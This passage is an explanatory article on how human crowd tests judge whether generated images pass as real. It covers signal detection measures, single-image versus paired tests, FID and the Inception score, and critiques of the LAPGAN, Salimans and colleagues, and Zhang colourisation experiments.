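# Can people tell generated images from real ones? Crowd tests of image generators, their cost and their reliability

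## What a real-or-generated test measures

An image generator is a program that learns from a large collection of pictures and then makes new ones of the same kind, starting from random numbers or a written description. Developers wanted human judges because they had no good numerical measure of image quality. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) that the leading generators of the time lacked an objective function, a quantity for ranking one model against another.

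Those generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (Denton, Chintala and colleagues, 2015) describes how one network turns random noise into an image. A second network receives either that image or a real one and estimates the probability that it is real, and the two networks are trained against each other. A test with human judges gives a person the second network's task. The person sees real and generated pictures in mixed order and judges whether each is real, and the experimenter counts the mistakes. Most generators today work on other principles, but the test has hardly changed.

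The number of mistakes judges make is easy to misread because it depends on how many pictures they see at once, how long the pictures stay on the screen, and how readily they call a picture generated.

### One picture or two

In a single-image test, the judge sees one picture and says whether it is real or generated. Psychologists call this a yes/no task, since the judge is in effect answering "is this generated?" In a paired test, the judge sees one real and one generated picture and says which is which. This is called two-alternative forced choice, or 2AFC.

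Some papers on generated images also use the name 2AFC for the single-image test, presumably because the judge there also chooses between two answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), who showed people one portrait at a time in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, state that their task is yes/no and not 2AFC. When a paper is less careful, readers can tell which test it used by checking how many pictures the judge saw at once. The same judge scores higher on pairs, by an amount worked out below.

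The simplest score is the fooling rate, the share of generated images that judges take for real. The error rate is the share of all images, real and generated, that judges misclassify. If half the images are real, guessing gives an error rate of 50% on average, however often the guesser answers "real". The fooling rate does depend on how often judges give that answer, and it reaches 100% for even a bad generator if they always do.

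Papers also use these names inconsistently. *HYPE* (2019), a benchmark of human judgment by Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, reports an error rate over real and generated images together. *Establishing an Evaluation Metric to Quantify Climate Change Image Realism* (2019), which applies the HYPE design to pictures of flooded streets, uses "error rate" for the share of judges who took an image for real, which for a generated image is the fooling rate. *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement* (2021) reports a "fool rate" for pairs. Its judges looked for three seconds at a photograph and a computer-sharpened version of a blurry copy, then guessed which came from a camera. The fool rate is the share of trials on which they chose the computer's picture. One wrong choice in a paired test misjudges both pictures, so a generator whose output nobody can tell from photographs scores 50%.

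### Sensitivity and response bias

Judges differ in how well they can tell generated images from real ones and in how suspicious they must be before they answer "generated". Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s and developed through experiments on hearing and vision, measures the two separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give the standard formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, and Landy derives them at more length in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*.

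The model treats the judge's impression of how fake a picture looks as a single number. Generated pictures get higher numbers on average, but the two groups overlap because some photographs look odd and some generated pictures look fine. The judge sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers "generated" whenever the number exceeds it. In the standard version, the numbers in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same standard deviation for both groups. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages in units of that standard deviation. Response bias is the position of the cut-off.

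Nobody can observe the impressions, but two shares suffice to recover both quantities. Let H be the share of generated images that the judge calls generated, and F the share of real images that the judge calls generated. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1; any spreadsheet will do the conversion. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart. The number c gives the leaning: zero for a neutral judge, negative for one who leans towards "generated", positive for one who leans towards "real". (Some authors drop the minus sign, which turns the meaning round.)

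Take two invented judges looking at the same images, half of them real.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images called generated (H) | 60% | 85% |
| Real images called generated (F) | 20% | 45% |
| Error rate | 30% | 30% |
| Fooling rate | 40% | 15% |
| d′ | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| c | +0.3 | −0.5 |

For judge A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.1. For judge B, the two values are 1.04 and −0.13, so d′ is about 1.2. The judges are about equally good at telling real images from generated ones, and they make the same number of mistakes. Yet a laboratory that happened to recruit people like A would report that the generator's images fool people 40% of the time, while one that recruited people like B would report 15% for the same generator.

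Actual judges can differ much more than this. Kim and colleagues gave one set of portraits to 19 vision-language models, which are AI systems that process both images and text. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 91% of the portraits made by ChatGPT-4o as real, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 3%. Judged by its fooling rate, ChatGPT-4o would therefore seem either nearly perfect or hopeless, depending on the judge. But the two judges had similar d′ values, about 1.1 and 1.3, calculated from their answers on the whole set. Almost all of the gap came from bias, with c at +1.45 for the Llama model and −1.10 for the Claude model.

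The 1,667 adults in the same comparison were far less biased. They recognised 85.7% of the real portraits and 84.7% of the generated ones, and their average c stayed near zero in every age group. Judges were less neutral when Zhou and colleagues tested small face pictures from a GAN called StyleGAN. They took 62.2% of the generated faces and 60.7% of the real faces for real. The d′ is practically zero, which suggests that the judges couldn't tell the two apart and leaned towards "real" for everything. The 62.2% figure alone therefore doesn't show that the generated faces looked more real than the real ones.

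The error rate is a safer measure than the fooling rate, because it would have been near 50% in that case, whichever answer people favoured. But it is still affected by bias. Stanislaw and Todorov list the proportion of correct yes/no answers among the measures that mix sensitivity with bias. In the study by Kim and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs generated. With real and generated images weighted equally, it was right 88.6% of the time, almost the same as people in their twenties (88.5%). Yet its sensitivity, measured by d′, was 3.4, compared with 2.3 for them. With no bias toward either answer, a d′ of 3.4 would have given about 96% correct.

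(A judge who catches everything has an H of 100%, and z(1) is infinite. The usual repair is to add half an answer to the count of "generated" answers and one to the number of images, separately for real and generated images, so that 132 out of 132 becomes 132.5 out of 133.)

Measuring d′ and c separately also shows whether a change in the score comes from better discrimination or only from more suspicion. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US government analysts half an hour of instruction in the typical flaws of generated images. Afterwards d′ was 0.36 higher, while c had changed by only −0.12, a shift that chance could explain, so the analysts had become better at telling generated images from photographs. If only c had changed, they would have caught more fakes but also rejected more photographs.

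The experimenter partly determines the judges' bias. According to Landy, a judge's cut-off shifts with how common they believe the signal to be and with the consequences of each kind of mistake. A judge who expects mostly fakes will call more pictures fake, so it matters whether the instructions disclose the mix. Zhou and colleagues told their judges that half the pictures were real and half were fake.

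The measure d′ is free of bias only if both groups of impressions are normally distributed with equal spread. Testing that assumption requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings, rather than yes/no answers. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as the more doubtful part. It may fail for generated images because a generator may produce both flawless pictures and obviously flawed ones, which would spread impressions of its images more widely than impressions of photographs.

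Papers often publish only the shares for all judges together, which can make d′ too low. Pooling judges A and B gives an H of 72.5% and an F of 32.5%, for a d′ of 1.05, lower than either judge's own. The drop is small here but grows as the judges' leanings diverge. A d′ recomputed from pooled shares therefore shows only the approximate size of the judges' d′.

### Comparing scores across the two tasks

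The theory also predicts how the same person would do on the other task, the single-image test. If half the pictures are real and half are generated, a neutral judge puts the cut-off midway between the two averages, d′/2 from each. The share of correct answers is then Φ(d′/2), where Φ, the inverse of z, gives the area under the normal curve to the left of a point.

In a paired test, the judge compares two pictures and picks the one that seems more fake, so no cut-off is needed. The difference between the judge's two impressions averages d′, but its standard deviation is √2 instead of 1 because it includes the noise from both pictures. The share of correct answers is therefore Φ(d′/√2). Dividing d′ by √2 instead of 2 gives a larger number, so the score is higher than when pictures are judged one at a time.

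| d′ | Correct, single images (neutral judge) | Correct, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

Judges A and B, who were right on 70% of single images, should be right on 78% and 79% of pairs. The choice of task matters little when accuracy is near chance. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports that people were right about 54% of the time on portraits. If those people were neutral, their d′ was 0.2, and they would have scored less than two points higher on pairs. The choice matters much more in the middle of the accuracy range. A paired test with a 40% fool rate, about what *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement* found for natural images other than its face portraits, corresponds to a d′ of 0.36. Judge A's fool rate on single images was also 40%, but with a d′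 three times as large, so the images in the paired test were much harder to tell from real ones.

The conversion is approximate because it assumes that the two impressions are independent, but in a sharpening experiment both pictures show the same face or scene, and a judge can compare them detail by detail. Using pairs prevents a bias towards answering "generated", since one picture of every pair is generated, but Landy notes that people often favour one of the two positions, for example whichever picture comes second.

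### Time on the screen

Denton and colleagues timed their judges because "accuracy is a function of viewing time". Exposure time is how long the picture is shown. After the picture disappears, an afterimage lingers on the retina and the brain keeps processing what it has received. Experimenters therefore follow the picture at once with a mask, a meaningless image that cuts the processing short. Denton and colleagues used a plain grey mask, while Zhou and colleagues flashed four patches of distorted texture for 30 milliseconds each.

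A plot of accuracy against exposure time is a psychometric function, a curve of performance against some property of the stimulus. In a single-image test, accuracy starts near 50%, when the flash is too brief to help, and rises with longer exposures. The curve should climb steeply and approach 100% for a crude generator, and would stay at 50% for a perfect one. Whole curves are awkward to compare, so researchers may reduce each one to a threshold, the exposure at which accuracy reaches a chosen level. Zhou and colleagues aimed for 75%, using an adaptive staircase, which shortens the exposure after correct answers and lengthens it after mistakes.

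Many studies set no limit on viewing time. Kim and colleagues let people take as long as they liked, and so did Kamali and colleagues, on the grounds that analysts at work have time to look. Both kinds of test are legitimate, but a brief flash tests whether an image passes as real at a glance, while unlimited time tests whether it still does under close inspection. An error rate is therefore incomplete without the exposure time.

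### Crowd workers, FID and what one picture can show

Most of the judges in these tests are crowd workers, people who do small tasks for pay through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Experimenters can recruit them quickly and never meet them. Salimans and colleagues, who used Mechanical Turk for their own test, warned that the score varies with how the task is set up and how motivated the workers are.

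The main rival to human judges is an automatic score, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID. A program feeds a large set of generated images and a large set of real ones, commonly 50,000 of each, through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and records the network's internal features for every image. It then fits a normal distribution to each set of features and computes the distance between the two. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, gives the formula:

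$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here μ is the average of the features and Σ their covariance (how they vary together), for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g). Lower is better. FID needs no judges, but it depends on which features Inception extracts. *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured an FID of 1.49 between two separate sets of real photographs, and 1.48 between real photographs and the output of a generator called RAR-XXL. By that score, the generator has no room to improve. But on the paper's own score, which is designed to respond to fine texture, the generator's output was about nine times as far from real photographs as one set of real photographs was from another.

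FID compares whole sets of images, while a human judge in a single-image test sees one picture at a time. One picture is enough to judge realism, but it cannot show how varied a generator's output is or whether the generator has copied its training pictures. Borji warns that a test of fooling people may even favour generators that memorise their training pictures or keep to a narrow range of subjects, since a copied photograph looks as real as the original.

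## Denton et al., 2015: fifteen volunteers and eleven exposure times

Vision scientists ran real-or-generated tests before GANs existed. In *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics*, Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge (2013) asked how well people know the fine structure of natural images and whether any statistical model of the time captured it. The models described only patches a few pixels across, cut from greyscale outdoor photographs.

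The experimenters made the fake patches by shuffling real ones. One model, independent component analysis, treats each patch as a mixture of fixed patterns whose amounts vary independently. They took 64 real patches and, for each pattern in turn, randomly reassigned the 64 amounts among them. Under the model, the new set is exactly as probable as the old one, so anything that looks wrong with it must be something the model leaves out.

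In this paired test, the observer saw two textures side by side for three seconds, one tiled from 64 real patches and the other from 64 fakes, and picked the real one. A tone immediately signalled whether the choice was correct, and after a mistake the pair reappeared with the real texture framed in white. Observers practised on 20 pairs per model, then judged 30 pairs for each model and patch size. Sixteen people judged six kinds of fake, and twelve judged another four.

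Observers were right 96% and 94% of the time against the two simplest models, and 71% and 67% of the time against two models designed to reproduce how contrast varies between patches. Against the best model, they did no better than guessing on the smallest patches (49%) but were right 74% of the time on the largest. Observers could tell every model's patches from real ones when the patches were 5 by 5 pixels or larger.

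A follow-up with three observers showed that they could recognize textures from the simplest models by the distribution of brightness alone. Gerhard and colleagues scrambled all the pixels within each texture, which destroys every shape but keeps that distribution, and the observers still picked the real one almost every time. People can evidently tell real images from generated ones by a cue unrelated to whether the objects look right.

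The models in this experiment could also be scored without observers, by likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to real images. The higher a model's likelihood, the more often people mistook its patches for real ones. Bethge later co-wrote *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015), which warned against relying on this agreement because the patches were small and the developers had fitted every model to the same objective, likelihood itself. The agreement might disappear for models trained with other objectives, as GANs are.

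### LAPGAN and its judges

Nobody can compute a GAN's likelihood directly, so Denton and colleagues estimated it by drawing 50,000 images from each generator and measuring how close real images lay to them. Their new generator scored −3,572 and a standard GAN −3,617, with standard deviations of about 350. They conceded that a plain normal distribution fitted to the training pictures could score far higher than either. When Theis and colleagues used this kind of estimate on handwritten digits, real digits scored 243 and the output of a crude clustering method scored 313. A measure that scores crude imitations above real images cannot rank generators, so there was a good case for asking people.

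The new generator, LAPGAN, uses one network to make an image 8 pixels square and two more to enlarge it, first to 14 pixels square and then to 28, adding finer detail at each step. In *The Eyescream Project*, the team's web page about the work, Soumith, Emily and colleagues recall that the first version's images impressed them at a glance but contained no actual object when they looked closer. They therefore built a second, class-conditional version, whose networks also receive a label such as "horse" or "truck".

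Fifteen volunteers judged the results in a single-image test. The real pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of animals and vehicles, each only 32 by 32 pixels. The volunteers looked at some of these beforehand. On each trial they saw one image, chosen at random from four sources: CIFAR-10, the two versions of LAPGAN, and the standard GAN. The image stayed up for one of 11 exposure times between 50 milliseconds and 2 seconds, also chosen at random, before the grey mask replaced it. The volunteer then clicked "real" or "generated". Denton and colleagues collected about 10,000 judgements and plotted how often people took images from each source for real at each exposure time.

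They put only three of the results into numbers. The last column below is a calculation from those numbers.

| Source | Taken for real | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | over 90% | |
| LAPGAN, class-conditional | about 40% | 1.5 |
| LAPGAN, no labels | plotted only | |
| Standard GAN | at most 10% | 2.6 |

The abstract gives the 40% figure for "our CIFAR10 samples", as if it held for LAPGAN in general, but the plot's caption gives it only for the class-conditional version. That version differs from the standard GAN in both its coarse-to-fine construction and its use of labels, so the 30-point gap shows their combined effect. The fair test of the paper's main idea is LAPGAN without labels against the standard GAN, and the paper gives only curves for that comparison. The baseline was not weak, since the team's version of the standard GAN made slightly sharper images than the original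 GAN paper had shown.

### What the numbers support

For the class-conditional images, the volunteers called 60% of the generated pictures and 10% of the real ones generated:

$$d' = z(0.60) - z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 \approx 1.5$$

For the standard GAN, the first share is 90%, and d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.6. Both d′ values are probably too low. Some of the published rates are bounds ("over 90%", "at most 10%"), and if the volunteers accepted 95% of the photographs, the first d′ would rise to 1.9. Pooling fifteen people's answers also lowers d′. The caption gives no exposure time for the three rates, so it isn't clear which viewing time these sensitivities apply to.

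The difference between the two generators is more reliable. The volunteers saw all four sources in one shuffled sequence, so they had to use the same cut-off for all of them. The share of photographs they rejected enters both d′ values and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves z(0.90) − z(0.60), about 1.0, regardless of any bias the judges had toward answering "real" or "fake". Fooling rates therefore rank generators correctly when the same judges see all the images mixed together.

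The ten thousand judgements come to about 667 per volunteer, and about 227 for each combination of source and exposure time. If those 227 were independent, a rate of 40% would have a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. But each of the fifteen volunteers made about fifteen of them, and people differ. Suppose the volunteers' own acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented but plausible figure). The choice of volunteers would then add an error of 15/√15, or 3.9 points, for a total of about 5. Averaging over all the exposure times would reduce the first error to about 1 point, but the 3.9 would remain, because the same fifteen people made the judgements at every exposure time.

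The error bars in the plot show the spread between volunteers (one standard deviation). To get the uncertainty of the average, a reader has to divide them by √15, or nearly 4.

None of this changes the main result, since a 30-point difference is far more than chance could explain. Chance could explain smaller differences, such as a dip in one curve between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

The experiment was small but well designed. The photographs controlled for response bias. Varying the exposure time let the team separate images that pass as real at a glance from those that still do after a longer look, which addressed a weakness they had noticed in their first version. Zhou and colleagues later built a benchmark on exposure time, but their shortest exposure was 100 milliseconds because web browsers cannot reliably time anything shorter.

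### What the reviewers asked

The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which has published the peer reviews. One reviewer liked the images but questioned nearly every step of the human test. The reviewer asked who the volunteers were, what the experimenters told them, and whether they knew which model's images they were looking at or which answer the team hoped for. The reviewer would have preferred strangers on Mechanical Turk, with neither the judges nor the experimenters knowing the source of an image.

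The authors' reply partly answers the first question. They ran the experiment at a company (presumably Facebook, where three of the four worked), and the "labelers" were employees whose contracts covered this kind of task. An internal legal review took the place of an ethics board. The volunteers were therefore colleagues of some sort. They may have known what GAN images tend to look like, which could have lowered the fooling rate, and they may have wanted to please, which could have raised it. The authors promised to clarify the text, but the published account of the test matches the one in the Denton and colleagues preprint almost word for word. The only substantive change is from "far more realistic" to "more realistic" in the comparison of LAPGAN's images with the standard GAN's.

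The reviewer also doubted that "real" had a clear meaning. A volunteer might not call a picture real if it was out of focus or showed an animal nobody could identify, and many genuine photographs fit that description at 32 pixels across. The volunteers accepted real photographs at a high rate, which suggests that they coped, but their answers don't show what they took "real" to mean for a generated blur. The reviewer suggested a paired test. By the conversion for pairs, a d′ of 1.5 corresponds to a fool rate of about 14%, and the standard GAN's 2.6 to under 4%. The ranking would have stayed the same, but the number in the abstract would have been much less striking.

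On timing, the reviewer also asked for a checkerboard or noise after each image instead of plain grey, and a small cross beforehand to show people where to look. Without such a mask, people shown an image for a nominal 50 milliseconds effectively see it for longer. This affects all four sources alike, so it makes the exposure times less precise, especially the shortest ones, without favouring any generator. The paper's text gives 11 exposure times, but the axis of the plot has labels for only ten.

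LAPGAN trained on crops of 28 by 28 pixels, and the project page lists the class-conditional images at that size, but CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 by 32. Denton and colleagues do not report whether they cropped the photographs to match. If they didn't, an observant volunteer could have sorted many images by size or sharpness alone, much as Gerhard's observers sorted textures by brightness, and the true fooling rate would be higher than 40%.

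Even with matching sizes, a picture of about a thousand pixels is too small to show most of the things that give a fake away, such as a malformed hand or garbled lettering. The team also had larger images, 64 and 96 pixels across, but reported no human test of them, and admitted that objects in the 96-pixel set lost their clear shape. A fooling rate of 40% on thumbnails therefore does not show how well LAPGAN would have done at the size of an ordinary photograph.

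No one repeated the test with fifteen other people or new images, so the 40% has no measured margin of error beyond the spread among the original judges. It is also hard to compare with results from other experiments, even those using the same kind of picture. Zhou and colleagues tested four newer generators on CIFAR-10, and their judges took between 14.6% and 28.2% of the generated images for real, compared with 40% for LAPGAN. Correcting for bias still doesn't put the newer generators ahead. From the published error rates, StyleGAN, the best of the four, has a d′ of about 1.5, the same as LAPGAN, and the other three have a d′ of 2.1 or 2.2, which would make them easier to spot than a generator from 2015. More likely, the judges were harder to fool, because Zhou and colleagues screened them for skill, paid them for each correct answer and let them look for as long as they liked.

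## Two Mechanical Turk tests of 2016: one image at a time, and side by side

The reviewer of the LAPGAN paper had asked for strangers as judges and for pairs instead of single pictures. In 2016 two teams published tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Salimans and colleagues, at OpenAI, showed workers one picture at a time. Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, showed them pairs, each with a colour photograph and a computer-coloured version of it.

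### The authors against the workers

Salimans and colleagues built a web page that asked workers to separate generated images from real ones. In the main test, half the pictures were CIFAR-10 photographs and half came from the team's best generator. Workers labelled 78.7% of them correctly, so the paper's abstract gives a human error rate of 21.3%. The researchers tried the task themselves and got more than 95% right.

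If neither group favored one answer over the other, the workers' 78.7% correct on single images corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of 1.6, and the authors' 95% to 3.3. The authors were therefore about twice as sensitive to the output of the same generator. With them as judges, the error rate in the abstract would have been under 5%.

Salimans and colleagues suggest that the workers either didn't know CIFAR-10 well enough or weren't trying hard enough. The first explanation is plausible because even a real photograph is blurry at 32 pixels across, and someone who has never seen the collection has to guess how bad a real one can look. Denton's volunteers looked at some real images beforehand. Salimans and colleagues had a further advantage because they had built the generator and presumably knew its typical flaws. They also had an interest in the images passing for real, but that bias would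 have lowered their score.

The web page could also tell workers when they had made a mistake. Salimans and colleagues found that results "change drastically" with this feedback, because workers learn from it where the flaws are, and the generator then looks worse. They don't give figures for the change or specify whether the workers who scored 78.7% had received feedback. Later experiments measured the effect of deliberate training. In any test that corrects judges as they go, their later answers are better informed than their first ones, so a generator would score worse in long sessions than in short ones.

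The workers' score is more useful for predicting whether casual viewers will accept the images, and the authors' score for finding out whether the images still contain visible flaws. Neither can be compared closely with earlier results. The workers' d′ of 1.6 is almost the same as the 1.5 of Denton's volunteers on LAPGAN, but this similarity means little when two groups of judges differed by 1.7 on the same generator. The paper also doesn't report how many workers took part in the CIFAR-10 test or how many answers they gave, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 78.7%.

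### Keeping one image in a hundred

The same paper introduced an automatic measure, the Inception score, which many later papers reported before FID displaced it. Inception, the object-recognition network, assigns each generated image x a probability for every label y it knows, written p(y|x). Averaging these over all the images gives p(y), the overall mix of labels. The score is

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$$

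where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and E takes the average over images. The score is high when the network recognises a definite object in each image and the objects differ from image to image.

To check the score against human judgment, Salimans and colleagues kept only the top-scoring 1% of generated images and ran the test again. The workers' accuracy fell from 78.7% to 71.4% (d′ from 1.6 to 1.1). The score's formula applies to a whole set, so they presumably ranked each image by its KL term, which is largest when the network gives one class a high probability. If so, the result means that people more often accept a generated image as real when it contains a recognisable object.

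Only the generated half of the pictures was different. If the workers judged the photographs as before, the whole drop of 7.3 points came from that half, and the fooling rate rose by twice as much, about 15 points, although the generator had not improved. A fooling rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper explains how the team chose the images.

On the other hand, workers still caught most of the fakes after the team had discarded 99% of the images. Salimans and colleagues recommend the score only as a rough guide and warn that a generator trained directly to raise it will produce adversarial examples, images that the network scores highly but that don't look right to people.

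### Digits that workers could almost never tell apart

The team's most quoted result is for MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Workers were right in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, and researchers at the same institution could not find any flaw that identified the generated digits. The paper calls these digits "completely indistinguishable" from the real ones.

Pure guessing would give 50% on average. The distance of the result from 50%, in standard errors, is

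$$z = \frac{0.524 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 2000}} = \frac{0.024}{0.0112} \approx 2.15$$

(This z is a test statistic, not the function z(p) used for d′.) If the votes were independent, people who were guessing would score at least this far from 50%, in either direction, about 3 times in 100. That is below the usual threshold of 5 in 100, so the votes are evidence against the claim they are supposed to support.

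The evidence is weak, however, and the advantage it points to is tiny. A score of 52.4% corresponds to a d′ of 0.12, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 50.2% to 54.6%. The calculation also assumes independent votes, but each worker probably cast many, as Denton's volunteers did. If that raised the variance by only a fifth, z would fall below 1.96 and the result would no longer be significant. So the votes establish neither that workers could tell the digits apart nor that they couldn't. "Nearly indistinguishable to these workers" would be a fair description.

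Some people may see the difference clearly even when the average is near 50%. *Text and Style Conditioned GAN for Generation of Offline Handwriting Lines* (2020) describes a similar test with lines of generated handwriting. Mechanical Turk workers were right 52.2% of the time, almost the same as for the digits, but the best tenth of them averaged 84.9%. With 14,875 responses, even the overall average is 5.4 standard errors above guessing, again assuming independence. The workers were paying attention, since they were right 89.5% of the time on images that the team had deliberately generated badly.

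Some of that last figure must be luck, because the team picked out the best workers after seeing their scores. If workers had judged 20 images each by guessing, the top tenth would have averaged about 69%. If all the workers gave equally many answers, the other nine-tenths averaged 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing, as one would expect if luck had raised the top group's scores. But 85% is hard to reach by luck unless each worker judged only a few images, so some people probably could recognise the generated handwriting.

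Many workers mistook the generated CIFAR-10 pictures for real ones, but the researchers did not. Both groups failed to tell the generated MNIST digits from real ones. For the digits, the researchers' failure to find a flaw, though informal, is therefore better evidence than the workers' average.

### Coloured photographs

Zhang and colleagues' program predicts only the colours of a photograph, starting from its greyscale version. Many things could plausibly be any of several colours, and a network trained to minimise its average error predicts a colour in between, which tends to be greyish brown. The team instead had the network predict a probability for each of 313 colours and gave rare colours extra weight in training.

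Automatic measures were little help in judging the results. On the team's measure of raw colour accuracy, their full method scored 89.5%, while painting every pixel grey scored 89.1%. So they had people judge the results in what they called a "colorization Turing test".

Each worker saw the original photograph and the recoloured version for one second each, at 256 by 256 pixels, and then had unlimited time to click on the one with fake colours. The paper describes the two pictures as "next to" each other, but *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors* (2017), which reused the procedure, describes two images in succession. If the pictures were shown in succession, the worker compared the second with a memory of the first.

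Each session began with ten practice pairs, with feedback on whether each answer was right, followed by forty test pairs without feedback. The practice let workers find out what to look for, and withholding feedback afterwards kept them from learning more during the test. Each worker could do only one session, which covered one colouring method, and 40 workers judged each method. The team posted all the sessions at the same time and assigned workers at random, so that no method could benefit from a more careless group of workers.

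| Colouring method | Workers fooled (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Colours copied from a random photograph | 13.0% ± 4.4 |
| Earlier program by Dahl | 18.3% ± 2.8 |
| Same network, trained on average error | 21.2% ± 2.5 |
| Same network, no extra weight for rare colours | 25.2% ± 2.7 |
| Rival program by Larsson and colleagues | 27.2% ± 2.7 |
| Full method | 32.3% ± 2.2 |
| Perfect copy of the original | 50% (by definition) |

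A perfect copy would score 50%, and the full method's 32.3% is about two-thirds of that. It beat every other program by more than chance could easily explain, except the one by Larsson and colleagues (p = 0.10).

The standard errors are larger than they would be if the judgements were independent. Excluding control pairs, the 40 workers judged about 1,440 pairs per method. With independent judgements, the standard error would be 1.2 points, but the team estimated 2.2 by resampling the data. If the 2,000 MNIST votes depended on one another to the same degree, their z-score would fall from 2.15 to about 1.2.

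A tenth of the trials were controls, in which the fake had the colours of an unrelated photograph. Workers caught these fakes 87% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that people understood the task and were paying attention. If attentive workers always caught such a fake and inattentive ones guessed, and were right half the time, the 13% miss rate would mean that 26% of the answers were guesses. Removing the same share of guesses from the main result would lower it from 32% to about 26%. That is the largest correction the controls could justify, because random colours sometimes suit a picture and would fool an attentive worker too.

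For some photographs, workers chose the computer's colours as the real ones more than half the time. The team noticed that the originals in these pairs often had a colour cast or unusual colours, while their program's colours were more typical. A perfect copy would score 50%, but a program could score higher by making photographs look more normal than they are. Chance also contributes to such cases. If every pair had the same 32% probability of fooling a worker, about one in five pairs judged ten times would still reach 50% or more.

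### Converting pairs to single images

Zhang's result looks better than that of Salimans and colleagues, since 32% is more than 21%, but the tasks differ. Workers picked the fake in 67.7% of pairs. By the formula for paired tests,

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(0.677) = 1.41 \times 0.46 \approx 0.65$$

and a neutral judge with that sensitivity would be right on Φ(0.65/2), or about 63%, of single images. The fooling rate would be 37%. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, use the same relation between the two tasks.

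Lesmes and colleagues point out that a preference for one of the two positions raises the score when the target is in that position and lowers it when the target is in the other. The net loss is small if the positions are random. A worker with a d′ of 0.65 who chose the second picture in 69% of identical pairs would be right just under 66% of the time, compared with 67.7% without the preference. Such a preference affects the score far less than a bias towards "real" affects the fooling rate in a single-image test. According to Lesmes and colleagues, most vision laboratories prefer forced choice for this reason, even though yes/no tasks give more precise thresholds from the same number of trials.

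A more serious problem is that the two pictures in Zhang's test show the same scene, as in the sharpening experiment, so the two impressions aren't independent. A strange scene looks fake whoever coloured it, and this part of the noise affects both impressions equally and drops out of the comparison. If the correlation between the two impressions is ρ, the share of correct answers in pairs becomes

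$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

With ρ = 0 this is the ordinary formula. With ρ = 0.5 (an invented value), 67.7% correct implies a d′ of 0.46, and the judge would be right on 59% of single images instead of 63%. Nobody measured ρ for these pictures. Showing them in succession could have the opposite effect and make the single-image figure higher, since a fading memory of the first picture adds noise that a single-image test doesn't have. The 63% therefore illustrates how the scales relate but doesn't predict single-image accuracy.

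People did judge recoloured photographs one at a time in *Deep Koalarization* (2017), which describes another colouring program. Forty-one people answered "Fake or real?" for twelve pictures, nine of them recoloured, and took the recoloured ones for real 45.87% of the time. This result can't be used to check the 37%, because the program was different, the team had picked nine results that they expected to fool people, and they give no acceptance rate for the three originals.

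An experiment with faces is a better check. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used 80 real faces and 80 generated by StyleGAN3. Some participants judged the faces one at a time and others judged them in pairs. The two faces in a pair seemed to match in gender and ethnicity but belonged to different people, so impressions of the two faces should have been closer to independent than in the colour test. If the theory is right, d′ should be the same for both tasks.

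| Participants | d′, single faces | d′, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers (exceptional at recognising faces) | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Volunteers of ordinary ability | −0.47 | −0.31 |
| Paid workers from Prolific | −0.49 | −0.32 |

The negative values mean that ordinary people judged the generated faces to be real more often than the real faces. When they saw a real and a generated face side by side, they identified the real one only 42% of the time, a fool rate of 58%.

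The theory fits these results fairly well. In each of the three rows, the paired test gave a d′ about 0.16 or 0.17 higher than the single-image test. With 54 to 69 people per group, chance could explain any one of these gaps. It is a less likely explanation for three gaps in the same direction, but in two further pairs of groups that had received brief training, one gap was just as large in the opposite direction and the other was close to zero. When accuracy is near chance, an error of 0.17 in d′ changes the single-image score by about three percentage points. For unrelated pictures, the conversion therefore seems good enough for a rough comparison between a paired result and a single-image result, but too imprecise to rank two generators that are close together.

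### Later versions of the paired test

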